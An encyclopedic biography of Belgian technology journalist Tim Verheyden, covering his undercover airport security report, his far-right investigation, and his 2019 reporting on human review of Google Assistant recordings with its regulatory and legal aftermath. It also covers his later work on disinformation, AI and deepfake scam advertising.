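# Tim Verheyden, technology journalist at VRT NWS

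## From undercover television to an investigation of the far right, 2004–2018

Tim Verheyden is a Flemish television journalist who reports on technology for VRT NWS, the news service of Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster, VRT. In 2004 he worked undercover at Brussels Airport for the commercial channel VTM, and by 2011 he had reported for VTM from several conflicts and disaster areas. In 2018, by then at VRT, he made a documentary about the private online conversations of Schild & Vrienden, a far-right youth movement.

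Belgium's language communities have separate public broadcasters. VRT serves Dutch speakers and RTBF serves French speakers. VRT NWS produces the daily radio and television news, several current affairs programmes and a news website, according to its *nws ombudsman*, a notice about the appointment of an ombudsman in 2017. Canvas and Pano also recur in Verheyden's career. Canvas is VRT's second television channel, which later showed his documentary series. Pano is VRT's investigative documentary programme, which went on air in October 2016 with the combined staff of two older programmes, Koppen and Panorama, according to The Movie Browser's programme database entry, *Pano*.

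Verheyden reported for and presented Telefacts, VTM's current affairs programme, which has run weekly since 1990. VTM competes with VRT for Dutch-speaking viewers.

Most of what Verheyden has disclosed about his early career is in two paragraphs he wrote in August 2011, at age 34, for a journalism class at the City University of New York (CUNY). The teacher posted them in CUNY's *Stroke of luck* (2011). Verheyden wrote that he had studied journalism in Hasselt, Belgium, and Hilversum, the Netherlands. He did not name the schools, give the years, or say how he came to VTM.

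### "Bomb Aboard"

In September 2004 VTM made public what Verheyden, then working for Telefacts, had found in three months undercover at Brussels Airport. Expatica (2004), an English-language news site for foreigners living in Europe, reported that the approaching third anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001 had prompted the investigation. Journeyman Pictures later distributed the film internationally as *Bomb Aboard*, and its summary under that title is the fullest description of the film.

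The film exposed weaknesses in how the airport vetted its staff and screened them at work. Verheyden used invented references to get a job with access to restricted areas, and he kept it for three months because nobody checked them. He then carried a suspicious-looking object past staff screening six times, and nobody asked about it. A former security guard told him that some colleagues reported checks they had never done. Expatica also reported that the airport authorities regularly employed people with criminal records for hold-ups or drug trafficking, and that these employees had access to airliners.

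The test that gave the film its title used a harmless plasticine replica of the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in the 1980s and killed 270 people. Expatica reported that Verheyden placed it on an American aircraft with 200 passengers and removed it before take-off.

The two accounts differ slightly. Expatica described Verheyden as an "airport worker" who used his own identity and changed certain personal details, while Journeyman Pictures called him a "security agent" with a fake curriculum vitae. Both could be true if he applied under his real name with a false work history, but the job matters because failing to check the references of security staff is a more serious lapse than failing to check those of a cleaner. The accounts also differ on where he left the dummy bomb. Expatica said it was on the aircraft, whereas Journeyman Pictures said he left it among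 goods bound for New York in the restricted area.

The federal minister of mobility, the Flemish socialist Renaat Landuyt, urged a calm response to what he called an "anecdote". The newspaper De Standaard printed the remark on 8 September, and the Flemish journalists' union reprinted it in its magazine, on journalist.be, among the season's odder quotations.

Landuyt was partly right. One reporter at one airport cannot measure how often screening fails, and Expatica did not say how many employees had criminal records. But the vetting failure lasted three months, and a single inattentive guard is unlikely to explain six uneventful trips through screening.

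Verheyden wrote in 2011 that the report had earned him a nomination for the Belgian Press Awards, but he did not give the year of the nomination or claim to have won. The film was evidently still gripping when the CUNY teacher, who had just met him, started it late one night and watched "breathlessly" to the end.

### Abroad for VTM, and a term in New York

Before 2011 Verheyden worked mainly as an international reporter. He lists assignments in Chernobyl, Yemen, Haiti, Pakistan, the countries of the Arab Spring and Norway, where he covered the massacre of July 2011, but he does not date the individual trips. By then he had also presented Telefacts for two years, so he started that job in about 2009.

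*How to Story* (Verheyden, Rumes and Fluit, 2014), a Dutch-language handbook for visual journalists, opens with a VTM reporter in a Cairo hotel room at the end of January 2011. His cameraman flew home the evening before, and the next colleague is at least ten hours away. A television reporter would normally wait, because an event without pictures counts for little in television news. But he has an iPhone and an ageing camcorder, brought as a spare in case the large cameras did not make it into Egypt. He goes to Tahrir Square alone, films himself walking through the growing crowd, and describes what he sees in one take, stumbles included.

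Verheyden found that a small camera let him stand closer to the people he interviewed, and they spoke straight into the lens. The pictures were not the best he had ever shot, but he thought they were right for that report.

This scene can't simply be read as biography, because the book states that its "I" does not exist and that its three authors merged their own stories into one narrator. The scene very probably belongs to Verheyden, though, since he was covering the Arab Spring for VTM. He also told a similar story that November, in a talk recorded in CUNY's *Tim Verheyden on working overseas and surviving in conflict zones* (2011). His notes for the talk mention a report shot on a small consumer camera, a first for his channel, after someone had confiscated the professional one. In the book, the cameraman had gone home, so Verheyden may have been describing another occasion in the talk.

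The rest of the notes cover practical matters, including working in large crowds, reporting live from Libya, and the hardships the work could involve, such as nights in a car, hardly any food and equipment failures.

Verheyden gave that talk as a member of the class. He had arrived at CUNY's journalism school in late August 2011 as a visiting scholar, and the teacher of Video Storytelling for the Web had invited him to join the students in their assignments. By then he had been a television reporter for at least seven years. He explained that continued learning is the best way to improve, however much experience one has. In November CUNY also introduced him as a scholar in Fulbright, the US government's exchange programme, whose grants can pay for a visiting scholar's stay. He was at the school until at least the middle of November; the date of his return is not public.

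The handbook includes some material from the course. Verheyden and colleagues quote Bob Sacha, a filmmaker who taught it, on how to choose a subject. Sacha advised starting from what interests the reporter and then asking what the story could change in the viewer's life. His example was a student's film about children from a poor part of New York who go to Kennedy airport every Christmas to sit in an aeroplane that never takes off.

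The handbook similarly advises reporters to tell stories through people rather than numbers, and to make viewers feel that they are living through the events. Verheyden repeated this advice after the book came out, in *How to Story*, an undated eventplanner.net interview for event organisers. He said a company had recently pitched him a story on food waste with files full of figures, and he could do little with it until there was a person to tell it.

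### The move to VRT

Verheyden left VTM for the public broadcaster VRT between 2011 and 2018. He still described himself as a VTM journalist in August 2011, and his first firmly dated work for VRT is the Pano film of September 2018. The exact date of the move, his reasons for it and his first assignments at VRT are not established.

The evidence in between is weak. The handbook's narrator recalls a workshop at VRT with the video journalist Matt Danzico, which might suggest that Verheyden was there by 2014, but the memory could be either co-author's. In the eventplanner.net interview, he spoke for "mainstream media" without naming an employer. Two later biographies, both undated, begin with him already at VRT and don't mention VTM. The International Journalism Festival's *Tim Verheyden* describes him as a senior reporter at VRT NWS who makes documentaries for Pano, and *Tim Verheyden*, from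 the speakers' agency Read My Lips, describes him as a journalist and documentary maker for VRT NWS and Canvas.

### The Schild & Vrienden documentary

VRT broadcast the film on 5 September 2018, as a 42-minute episode of Pano. Schild & Vrienden ("Shield and Friends") presented itself as a movement for Flemish identity and family values. Its members cleared litter from the streets and donated blood in the organisation's name. They also campaigned against mass migration and for a Christian Flanders, and spread memes to change how their followers thought. This description comes from *Behind the scenes of the Flemish Alt-Right*, VRT's page offering the film to foreign channels. VRT groups Schild & Vrienden with the American alt-right and the European identitarians, movements that define nations by ethnic and cultural descent.

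Verheyden followed the group's leader, Dries Van Langenhove, for six months. He filmed actions, speeches and meetings, including one with the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Besides this public material, he obtained the group's closed conversations on Facebook and on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The Facebook group had almost 900 members and the Discord group about 200.

It is unclear how Verheyden gained access to the hidden groups. VRT says he "climbed up their militarist ranks", which, taken literally, would mean he rose inside the organisation as a member. But he also filmed the leader's speeches and meetings for half a year, which would have been hard to do unnoticed. VRT does not explain whether he joined under a false identity, whether a member gave him access, or whether its sales department was exaggerating. The deception in "Bomb Aboard" was part of the evidence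 because it tested the airport's vetting, whereas in the film on Schild & Vrienden it was only a way to reach the messages. Viewers abroad have to rely on the broadcaster's account of how he did so.

Verheyden found hundreds of racist, antisemitic and sexist contributions among the more than 67,000 messages, memes and comments in the material. VRT also reports that members referred more than once to a race war, called for arms, and posted pictures of themselves with weapons and the words "totally ready". According to the festival's biography of Verheyden, the conversations also revealed intentions to infiltrate institutions and change Belgian society. In a short English report, *VRT uncovers racist and sexist face of right wing group*, VRT NWS summarised the film as showing an organisation whose members were well dressed and well spoken in public, while racist and sexist talk was rife in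 their closed network.

If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, the offensive contributions that VRT counts make up less than 1.5% of the 67,000 total. The true share may be higher, since VRT does not say whether the team went through all of them or stopped once it had enough. VRT also does not say how many people wrote the offensive messages, and a few prolific members would indicate a different problem from several hundred occasional ones. None of this affects the film's main claim, which is about a contrast. That claim depends on whether people with standing in the group wrote such messages or let them pass, which a total cannot show.

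VRT's credits name Verheyden as reporter and VRT's own studios as the production company, but don't name the rest of the team. The editor responsible for Pano was Pascal Seynhaeve, who had run several of VRT's current affairs magazines since 2010 and co-founded the programme in 2016. *Pascal Seynhaeve*, a biography from the Association for International Broadcasting, lists the report on Schild & Vrienden first among those that put Pano on the front pages.

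The Dutch public broadcaster NPO and Belgium's RTBF licensed the film, and INPUT, an international conference where public broadcasters screen each other's programmes, selected it for 2019. The same year, the International Journalism Festival in Italy held a session on Verheyden's investigation. The festival's announcement, *Infiltration of the Belgian far right*, nearly repeats VRT's own wording, so it does not independently confirm what the film found.

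A criminal case followed the broadcast. VRT and the festival wrote their summaries to present a film, and they describe the journalists' side. The summaries do not cover the proceedings, the judgments or Van Langenhove's reply to the programme.

### Towards technology

Biographies written after the film describe Verheyden as a specialist. The International Journalism Festival calls him the newsroom's expert "in all things digital" and says he focuses on disinformation and the influence of social media on society. Read My Lips lists a series on Facebook and one on privacy, both for Canvas, and the 2019 discovery that Google was listening to what people said around its Google Home speakers.

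Neither he nor a colleague explains the change in any of these biographies, in the handbook or in the interview about it. The Schild & Vrienden film plausibly led him to cover the influence of social media on society, because to make it he had to study how a political movement used a Facebook group, a Discord server and memes. The order could equally be the reverse. The biographies are undated, so VRT may have put him on the story because he already followed social media.

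Verheyden's older interest in how journalists use technology to reach an audience is easier to document. The narrator of the handbook had learned on Tahrir Square what a phone could do for a reporter, and in the eventplanner.net interview Verheyden talked at length about television moving from the living room to smartphones and tablets. He pointed to VICE News, which had put a series from inside Islamic State online before mainstream channels took it up. He also said that Reed Hastings of Netflix, whom he had met the week before, had predicted that television as people knew it would be dead in 20 years. Verheyden himself expected it to survive as a screen of apps, with a flickering notice when the live news was about to begin. He did not discuss what technology companies do with the people who use their products.

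## The Facebook series and the Google Assistant recordings, 2019

In January 2019, four months after the film on Schild & Vrienden, Verheyden turned to what technology companies do with their users' data. On 21 January Canvas showed the first of three 45-minute episodes of "Facebook en ik" ("Facebook and me"), which he presented. Facebook was about to turn 15 and had roughly 2.3 billion users.

The series covered how Facebook grew out of a student yearbook, how it affected well-being, privacy and democracy, and what the company planned next, according to VRT's *Facebook and me*, a page offering the series to foreign channels. Verheyden travelled to interview academics, authors, journalists, engineers, entrepreneurs, and current and former Facebook employees. The makers also ran their own tests. RTL licensed the series for the Netherlands.

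The first episode, "For sale: your deepest feelings", was about privacy. According to the episode summary in FlickList's *For sale*, Verheyden tried to find out from Facebook what it knew about him and who it shared the information with. He also interviewed Michal Kosinski, a data researcher who studies what people's online behaviour reveals about them.

Verheyden also investigated whether Facebook listens to people through their phones. Many users suspect this when they see an advertisement for something they have just talked about. Neither VRT nor FlickList reports what he concluded. The recordings that VRT made public six months later came from a Google product, so they do not show whether Facebook listens to its users.

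### A leak from a subcontractor

On 10 July 2019 VRT NWS reported that people working for Google were listening to what users said to Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant for smartphones and Google Home smart speakers. The technology blog Pixel Envy credited the story to Lente Van Hee, Ruben Van Den Heuvel, Tim Verheyden and Denny Baert in *Google Confirms Audio Recordings from Home Devices Are Reviewed by Humans*.

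How the four divided the work is mostly unknown. The English version, VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, uses "we" throughout. Two articles on technology sites, BetaNews' *Yes, Google really is listening in on what you say* and ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings*, name only Verheyden as having received the recordings, and neither explains what his three colleagues did. The speakers' agency Read My Lips credits the discovery to Verheyden alone.

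The Google Assistant story grew out of a Bloomberg report in April 2019 that thousands of people listened to requests made to Alexa, Amazon's assistant. Afterwards, the VRT reporters spoke to a man who worked for a Google subcontractor. He showed them the system through which he received recordings, and they were able to listen to more than a thousand. Three sources in all confirmed to VRT how the work was done.

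ITPro calls the contractor "Peter", a pseudonym. He also shared recordings with the Dutch public broadcaster NOS, which published its own story the same day, *Google-medewerkers luisteren Nederlandse gesprekken mee* (Meindertsma and Schellevis, 2019). According to NL Times' *Google listening in on Dutch conversations*, he told NOS he thought people should realise that others were listening in. A few dozen of the clips involved Dutch people.

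Several outlets, including ITPro and MIT Technology Review, wrote that VRT had received "thousands" of recordings. VRT's own figure is "more than a thousand".

The reporters heard addresses and other sensitive details in the recordings and used them to find the speakers. They then played people the clips. One man said the voice was undeniably his own. A couple from Waasmunster, a municipality in East Flanders, immediately recognised their son and grandchild.

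These visits made the story much stronger. A reporter can't easily tell where a leaked audio file came from, but a speaker who recognises his own voice confirms that it is real. VRT does not say how many people the team looked for or found.

### How a recording reached a human listener

Kumandan and Spurr's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2019), filed for the first American plaintiffs, describes how Google Assistant listens for its wake word, partly by quoting Google's help pages. A device with the Assistant constantly records snippets of a few seconds and checks them for "Okay Google" or "Hey Google". It holds this sound in its working memory and overwrites it as new sound comes in. Nothing should leave the device until the software detects the wake word.

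Once it does, a light or an on-screen signal comes on and the device starts sending sound to Google, including the few seconds that contain the wake word. Google's computers turn the speech into text and work out a response. For some recordings, the process continues with a person:

1. Speech recognition software produces a written version of the recording. VRT reported that Google passes on commands the software finds difficult to analyse.
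2. Google removes the user name and puts a serial number in its place.
3. A contractor logs in to a secure part of an online tool and opens a list of recordings with their automatic transcripts.
4. The contractor corrects the transcript, down to the coughs and the "audible commas", and notes whether the speaker is a man, a woman or a child. Anyone unsure how to spell a name or an address looks it up on Google or Facebook.
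5. Google uses the corrected text to improve its speech recognition.

Peter said he and his colleagues did about a thousand transcriptions a week. He had to mark recordings that were not commands so that Google could update the system, NL Times reported.

A false accept occurs at the start of this process, when the software mistakes a similar-sounding word for the wake word "Okay Google" and the device sends whatever follows. Pressing the wrong button on a phone can have the same effect. The people in the room may not notice the light, since they have no reason to look for it.

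VRT counted 153 recordings of conversations in which nobody had clearly said the wake word. They included bedroom conversations, parents talking to their children, heated arguments and business calls full of private information.

One contractor told VRT that he had to describe a recording of a woman who was in definite distress. NL Times quotes what appears to be the same account, in which he remembered a long excerpt with a lot of commotion and felt that physical violence was involved. VRT's sources said they had clear instructions to mark account numbers and passwords as sensitive, but none for a recording like this. The reporters do not say that they heard the recording themselves, although MIT Technology Review listed it among the leaked clips.

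The Belgian trade publication Computable divided 153 by a thousand and called the result a 15% margin of error, which is misleading as a measure of how often the assistant makes mistakes. The clips had already gone to human reviewers, and if Google chose them partly because the software had trouble processing them, false accepts were probably more common among them than among recordings in general. Peter may also have picked out the more alarming ones. He told NOS that he had heard dozens of private conversations, but he handled a thousand clips a week and would be expected to have heard more if 15% of them were private conversations. The 153 clips do show that false accepts reached human listeners regularly enough for one contractor to collect many of them.

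### Google's reply

Google's Belgian spokesman told VRT that language experts transcribed a small number of recordings and that this work was crucial to products such as the Assistant. On 11 July, Google product manager David Monsees wrote in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that the experts knew the accents and nuances of each language and reviewed about 0.2% of all audio snippets. He said that false accepts happened "rarely" and that users could turn off the storage of their recordings or have them deleted automatically.

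Monsees also accused the contractor of breaking Google's data security policies by leaking confidential recordings, and promised a full review of safeguards "to prevent misconduct like this". He said Google would look for ways to explain its use of human listeners more clearly, but he did not promise to end the practice.

The 0.2% figure is hard to check, and it makes the practice sound smaller than it was. VRT reported that around a dozen people handled the Dutch-language recordings. If each transcribed a thousand a week, they would have heard more than 600,000 a year in one fairly small language. Computable put the number of reviewers at several dozen, which would make the total larger.

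In its first statement to VRT and NOS, Google said that the recordings were not linked to personally identifiable information. Monsees made the narrower claim that they were "not associated with user accounts" during the review, and VRT's sources supported this, saying they saw serial numbers in place of names. Galindo presented the two claims together in *Google admits employees listen to recorded conversations after leaked audio*, published in The Brussels Times. But removing names from the files did not remove names and addresses spoken aloud, and the reporters used those details to find people. VRT found that reviewers also often learned who was speaking, because their work required them to look up names.

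VRT's evidence shows that some recordings identified the speaker, but not what share did. A request to set an alarm, for example, usually does not reveal who is speaking.

The accounts also conflict on background conversations. Monsees wrote that Google told reviewers not to transcribe them, while one of VRT's sources said he had to describe the recording of the distressed woman. Both may be accurate if contractors marked such clips without writing out every word. A contractor still has to listen to a private conversation to tell that it isn't a command.

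People disagreed about whether users had consented to any of this. Google disclosed in its terms that it stored recordings, but neither VRT nor NOS found any mention there of people listening to them. In a video, Google's Dutch branch had assured users that it was not eavesdropping on them. Computable quoted the privacy activist Matthias Dobbelaere-Welvaert, who called the omission from the terms an enormous breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It also quoted Inti De Ceukelaire, an ethical hacker, who pointed out that people setting up a Google Home could choose not to send their user data to Google, though he agreed that the company could be more open. According to NL Times, however, the set-up process asked users to switch on the storage of recordings to get the assistant's "full functionality".

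Frank Jennings, a lawyer who spoke to ITPro, thought the GDPR allowed a company to use people to improve speech recognition. He thought the main question was whether Google had been transparent about it. A lack of transparency seems the strongest complaint against Google, because it would hold even if every reviewer behaved well and the software never made a mistake.

The leak was itself a breach of privacy, because a contractor gave journalists recordings of people who had not consented, and the journalists listened to them. But VRT probably could not have tested Google's assurances any other way, since Google controlled the recordings and its terms did not mention the reviewers.

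### Regulators and Google's changes

The Belgian data protection authority reacted within a day. Its chairman, David Stevens, said on the radio that the recordings were clearly personal data and that the authority would "probably" investigate, Galindo reported in *Belgium considers investigation into leaked Google Home recordings*. Philippe De Backer, the outgoing privacy minister, had called for an investigation. Stevens replied that the authority could act on a complaint or on its own initiative, but not on a minister's instructions. He wanted to know how Google stored the recordings and what else it used them for. It is unclear whether an investigation followed.

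Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner and the lead regulator for Google in Germany, took the firmest action. On 1 August he opened a procedure to stop Google's human review for three months, the longest the GDPR allows for such an emergency measure. MLex's *Google's smart speakers' GDPR compliance under investigation in Germany* (2019) traced the move to the July reports about the leak. Google avoided an order by promising to suspend the practice throughout the EU for those three months, according to The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019).

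Google had apparently stopped by then. Drozdiak and Turner (2019) reported in *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* that the Irish regulator, which oversees Google and Apple in Europe, said Google had ceased the processing in mid-July. Google later described this as an immediate global pause. Caspar's procedure therefore probably didn't cause the pause, but it turned a voluntary step into a commitment to a regulator.

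On 23 September 2019, the date that Fortune (2019) gives, the company apologised for not making its use of data easy to understand. It set out its changes in Google's *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*:

- The setting for storing recordings would now state that human reviewers might listen.
- Google would not include existing users' recordings in human review until they had confirmed that setting again.
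- Users would be able to adjust how readily a device responded to sounds like the wake word.
- Google would add privacy filters to the review process and delete most stored recordings after a few months.

The second change mattered most, because it meant asking people for a decision they had not knowingly made before. The announcement was less convincing on false accepts. Google wrote that the Assistant already deleted a recording as soon as it detected an unintentional activation. That safeguard fails when the software does not detect the error, which is evidently why the 153 conversations had not been deleted. Google also promised further measures to identify such recordings and keep them out of human review.

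Read My Lips says that Verheyden's work led Google to amend its privacy conditions worldwide. "Worldwide" is fair, since Google described the pause as global and announced the new settings for its users in general. "Privacy conditions" is less precise, because Google announced changes to a setting, its review process and how long it kept recordings, but did not mention rewriting its terms.

The cause of the pause is harder to establish because Google's announcement refers only to "concerns" it had heard recently and does not name VRT. The timing, however, strongly suggests that the Belgian and Dutch reports prompted it. Drozdiak and Turner note that Bloomberg had already described human review at Amazon, Google and Apple in the spring. Google stopped only in July, days after the public learned of actual recordings and of people who recognised the voices in them.

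The September changes had more than one cause. Apple suspended its review of Siri recordings around the start of August, after a report in The Guardian, and said users would later be able to choose whether to take part. Amazon began letting Alexa users opt out on 2 August. Regulators in Ireland and the United Kingdom were questioning the whole industry, and by the end of the month Hamburg was also investigating Facebook's transcription of voice messages, as Fortune (2019) reported. Google would probably have had to change something by the autumn even without the leak.

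The leak also helped create some of that wider pressure. A whistleblower who described the review of Dutch Siri recordings contacted the news site Nu.nl after the NOS reports on Google, according to DutchNews' *Dutch Siri recordings are being listened to by Apple contractors* (2019). Read My Lips could reasonably say that VRT and NOS prompted Google's pause and contributed to the new settings, but the claim that one documentary changed those settings goes too far.

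### The lawsuits in California

On 25 July 2019, fifteen days after VRT's report, Asif Kumandan, Melissa Spurr and Spurr's child sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California. They alleged that Google had recorded them without consent when nobody had used the wake word. Their complaint relies heavily on VRT's findings and links to the English article, but they overstated the findings by claiming VRT had reported that Google was recording millions of people without their consent. VRT had written that millions of people had installed Google's speakers. The Galvan family also cited the Belgian report in a second Californian suit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) noted.

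The court combined these cases with a third, and the litigation lasted seven years. The plaintiffs asked to represent three groups: buyers of Google devices, users the Assistant had recorded because of a false accept, and users whose recordings had gone to a human reviewer. In December 2022, the date given by the marketing news site PPC Land, Judge Beth Labson Freeman allowed only the buyers to proceed as a class and turned down the other two groups, which were closest to what VRT had found.

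In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle the lawsuit without a trial, while denying wrongdoing. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reported that users also accused the company of using their conversations for targeted advertising. VRT had not claimed this in 2019, when its reporters wrote that Google was interested in how people spoke, not in what they said.

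The settlement brought back the groups the judge had earlier refused to certify. It covers users and members of their households if a false accept recorded them or if Google disclosed their conversations to outside reviewers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, Freeman gave final approval on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10, while the lawyers receive about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs. Google did not have to pay immediately because the lawyers still had to submit a proposed judgment for the court to enter.

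## Privacy, disinformation, AI and scam advertising since 2021

Between 2021 and 2024 Verheyden made three more documentary series for Canvas, on privacy, disinformation and AI. In 2025 he wrote about AI for VRT NWS's website, and early in 2026 he told colleagues at other public broadcasters about a Pano investigation of scam advertisements on Facebook.

### Three series for Canvas

Verheyden's two-part documentary "Privacy en ik" ("Privacy and me") began on 25 March 2021. In episodes of about 50 minutes each, he asked how much pressure people's privacy was under. *Participating expert Documentary 'Privacy en ik' (Tim Verheyden)* (2021), an entry in the research database of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), lists the episodes as "We zijn gezien" ("We have been seen") and "Datazwendel" ("Data swindle"), and names Paul De Hert, a law professor at the university, as a participating expert.

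VUB dates the second episode to 31 March, while TheTVDB's *Privacy en ik* (2021), an entry in a user-edited television database, gives 1 April. The later date is more likely, because TheTVDB lists the series as a Thursday programme and both 25 March and 1 April were Thursdays.

The series treated the pandemic as a possible turning point for privacy, like the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later attacks in Paris and Brussels. The comparison probably reflects a worry that governments extend surveillance in an emergency and then keep it. The second title suggests that Verheyden also looked at companies that trade in personal data, which would make the series more similar to his work on Facebook and Google. VUB does not record what De Hert told him or whether the series concluded that the pandemic had reduced people's privacy.

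"Fake news en ik" followed in December 2022, also in two parts. Verheyden investigated how fake news works and how it affects what people think and do, according to TheTVDB's *Fake news & ik* (2023). The effect is much harder to establish, because a reporter can trace who made a false story and how it spread, but to show that it changed anyone's mind he needs to know what they believed before. TheTVDB lists no experts or tests that would show how Verheyden approached this. It gives 8 December as the date of both the first and the latest broadcast, so either Canvas showed both episodes that evening or a contributor entered only the first date.

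The third series, "Het digitale dilemma" ("The digital dilemma"), appears in VRT's *Lijst voorbeelden KPI 3*, a list of socially relevant programmes for 2024 that serve as examples for one of the broadcaster's performance indicators. VRT gives the theme as AI but describes the series more broadly as an investigation of how technological innovation affects people and society, so AI may have been one of several subjects. The list's only other entry on AI is a radio special about AI in music. The exact broadcast dates, experts and conclusions of "Het digitale dilemma" are not established.

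### Articles on AI in 2025

In May 2025, *Vernieuwde AI-app van Google die realistische video's mét geluid maakt* (Verheyden, 2025) covered an updated Google app that made realistic videos with sound. According to its full headline, the app raised questions about fake news.

The software was evidently Veo 3, Google's new video generator. According to CTV News' *Videos from Google's new AI video generator stir awe and alarm*, earlier programs often produced blurred, jerky pictures, whereas Veo 3 could match speech to a speaker's lips. The technology analyst Carmi Levy told CTV News that the usual signs of an AI-made video were "impossible to see" in one clip of a stand-up comedian telling a joke. The sound mattered as much as the picture, because a convincing fake of a politician or newsreader usually has to talk.

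Verheyden wrote about chatbots in early September 2025. The headline of *AI-chatbots verspreiden steeds vaker nepnieuws* ("AI chatbots spread fake news more and more often") (Verheyden, 2025) also included a quotation saying that one in three answers contained wrong information. He was almost certainly reporting on a study by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) gave the same proportion that week for the ten most popular chatbots.

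Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate had doubled in a year and pointed to two changes. AI companies had made their chatbots answer more questions instead of declining, and had given them access to the web. A chatbot that declines to answer cannot repeat a falsehood, so some of the increase since 2024 may come from fewer refusals rather than from chatbots getting more of their answers wrong.

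The headline figure of a third comes from NewsGuard's AI False Claims Monitor, which tests how chatbots handle false claims already in circulation, so it doesn't measure the error rate for everyday questions, which could be much lower. But even a lower rate would matter in Flanders, where more than a quarter of the news audience uses generative AI to look up news topics, according to a survey that VRT (2026) cited.

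These headlines are weak evidence of Verheyden's own opinions. The one-in-three figure comes from NewsGuard, the remark about undetectable video is Levy's, and editors often write headlines. It is unclear how dangerous Verheyden considers AI or whether he wants governments to regulate it more strictly.

### The scam advertisements

Verheyden discussed the Pano investigation in Eurovision News Spotlight's *Spotlight Review #15*, a recorded meeting for members of the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters. The recording is undated, but the meeting also covered the internet blackout in Iran in early 2026, and the documentary was recent at the time. His exact role in the film is not given, but he was probably its reporter, as he had been for the film on Schild & Vrienden.

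The film was about fraud that reached people across Europe through Facebook advertisements. The advertisements used deepfakes, AI-made videos in which a real person appears to say something they never said. The team followed the trail to Serbia, where a call-centre whistleblower explained the system behind the advertisements.

An advertisement can attract thousands of people cheaply, but persuading someone to hand over a large sum usually takes personal contact. Presumably the deepfakes brought in the names and telephone numbers, and the call centre staff in Serbia did the persuading. This would explain why Eurovision News Spotlight calls the scamming "industrialised".

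A former or current employee can describe the business behind the advertisements, which themselves show only someone else's face and an account that may be gone the next day. But an insider, like the contractor who leaked the Google recordings, knows his or her own workplace best, and reporters cannot tell from one call centre how much of the fraud in Europe the same people ran.

Victims lost "hundreds of thousands of euro", which could mean the losses of each victim or of all of them together. It cannot plausibly be the total for Europe. Belgians alone reported losing about €20 million to two kinds of investment fraud in the second half of 2025, according to figures from the Belgian financial regulator, the FSMA, in The Brussels Times' *Warning issued over 'exclusive advice' scams as Belgians lose millions*. They lost more than €10.5 million of this to fraudulent trading platforms, most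 of which offered fake cryptocurrency investments, and the other €9.5 million to scammers who offered "exclusive advice" in WhatsApp groups.

In the WhatsApp fraud described by the FSMA, fake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram invited people to join a group for exclusive market insights and investment advice. The scammers mainly targeted Dutch-speaking men aged 50 to 69. The FSMA counted 263 victims and an average loss of €73,000, but the total of €9.5 million works out to about €36,000 per victim. The higher average would make sense if only about half of the victims had said how much they lost. On either figure, a person who lost hundreds of thousands of euros lost far more than most. The FSMA did not link these cases to the call centre in Serbia.

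The Austrian public broadcaster ORF also investigated deepfake advertisements on Facebook. Its reporter Eva Wackenreuther told the same meeting that the investigation began when an ORF newsreader appeared in one. ORF then found a wide network of bot accounts selling bogus supplements and medicines in several languages. The scammers adapted the advertisements to each country, using a news presenter whom viewers there trusted and a local version of a "doctor" who gave advice on subjects such as covid-19.

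Eurovision News Spotlight says in its introduction that VRT and ORF exposed one scam network together, but its more detailed account suggests two separate investigations. ORF started from its own newsreader and followed the sale of supplements, while only VRT's part describes the trail to the Serbian call centre. It is unclear whether the two teams shared sources or material.

It is not established how many advertisements Pano found or whether Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replied. Meta had answered a similar charge in October 2024, when the Dutch consumer programme Radar found that Instagram did little about fake advertisements using well-known Dutch people. In a statement printed in Radar's *Reactie Meta* (2024), the company said its rules forbade such advertisements, that it had put "substantial resources" into tackling them, and that its enforcement had improved significantly.

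A year later Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that make this answer look weak. Meta had projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10% of its 2024 revenue, and it estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day, according to *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' page on the reporters' prize-winning work. Because the 10% includes banned goods, the projected share from scams alone was smaller. At 15 billion a day, scam advertisements were too common to be a few exceptions that had slipped past Meta's checks, and the company stood to lose income by removing them. It may still really have spent heavily on enforcement. ORF had a similar experience with Facebook, which took down some of the advertisements ORF had found but left many online.

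European law offers limited help against scam advertising. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, national authorities can appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* describes one of them, the Vienna Institute for Applied Telecommunications, where Valentine Auer and three colleagues search Facebook, Instagram and Google for fraud. The four can report individual advertisements, but scammers who use AI can quickly make new ones. An investigation that traces a scam to its call centre at least gives the police a lead.

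### Present role

Verheyden's most recent known work is from mid-2026, when VRT named him as a host of "Shot by AI", a live studio show about AI in the media. VRT staged the show as part of Flanders Technology & Innovation Brussels. Its report on the show is undated but appears above an item dated 9 June 2026. Verheyden and his co-host, Pieter Van Leugenhagen, asked Flemish and international experts how media could use AI while keeping their creativity, credibility and independence. VRT opens its report with the view that AI should not decide what makes the news, but does not attribute this view to either host.

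The two men also present "Virtual", a podcast about technology and its impact on society. PodcastAI's *Podcast over all things tech met Pieter Van Leugenhagen en Tim Verheyden* lists weekly second-season episodes from October 2025. One was about Flanders in the age of AI, another about browsers, glasses and bots in America, and a third about three weeks with the Meta Ray-Ban Display smart glasses.

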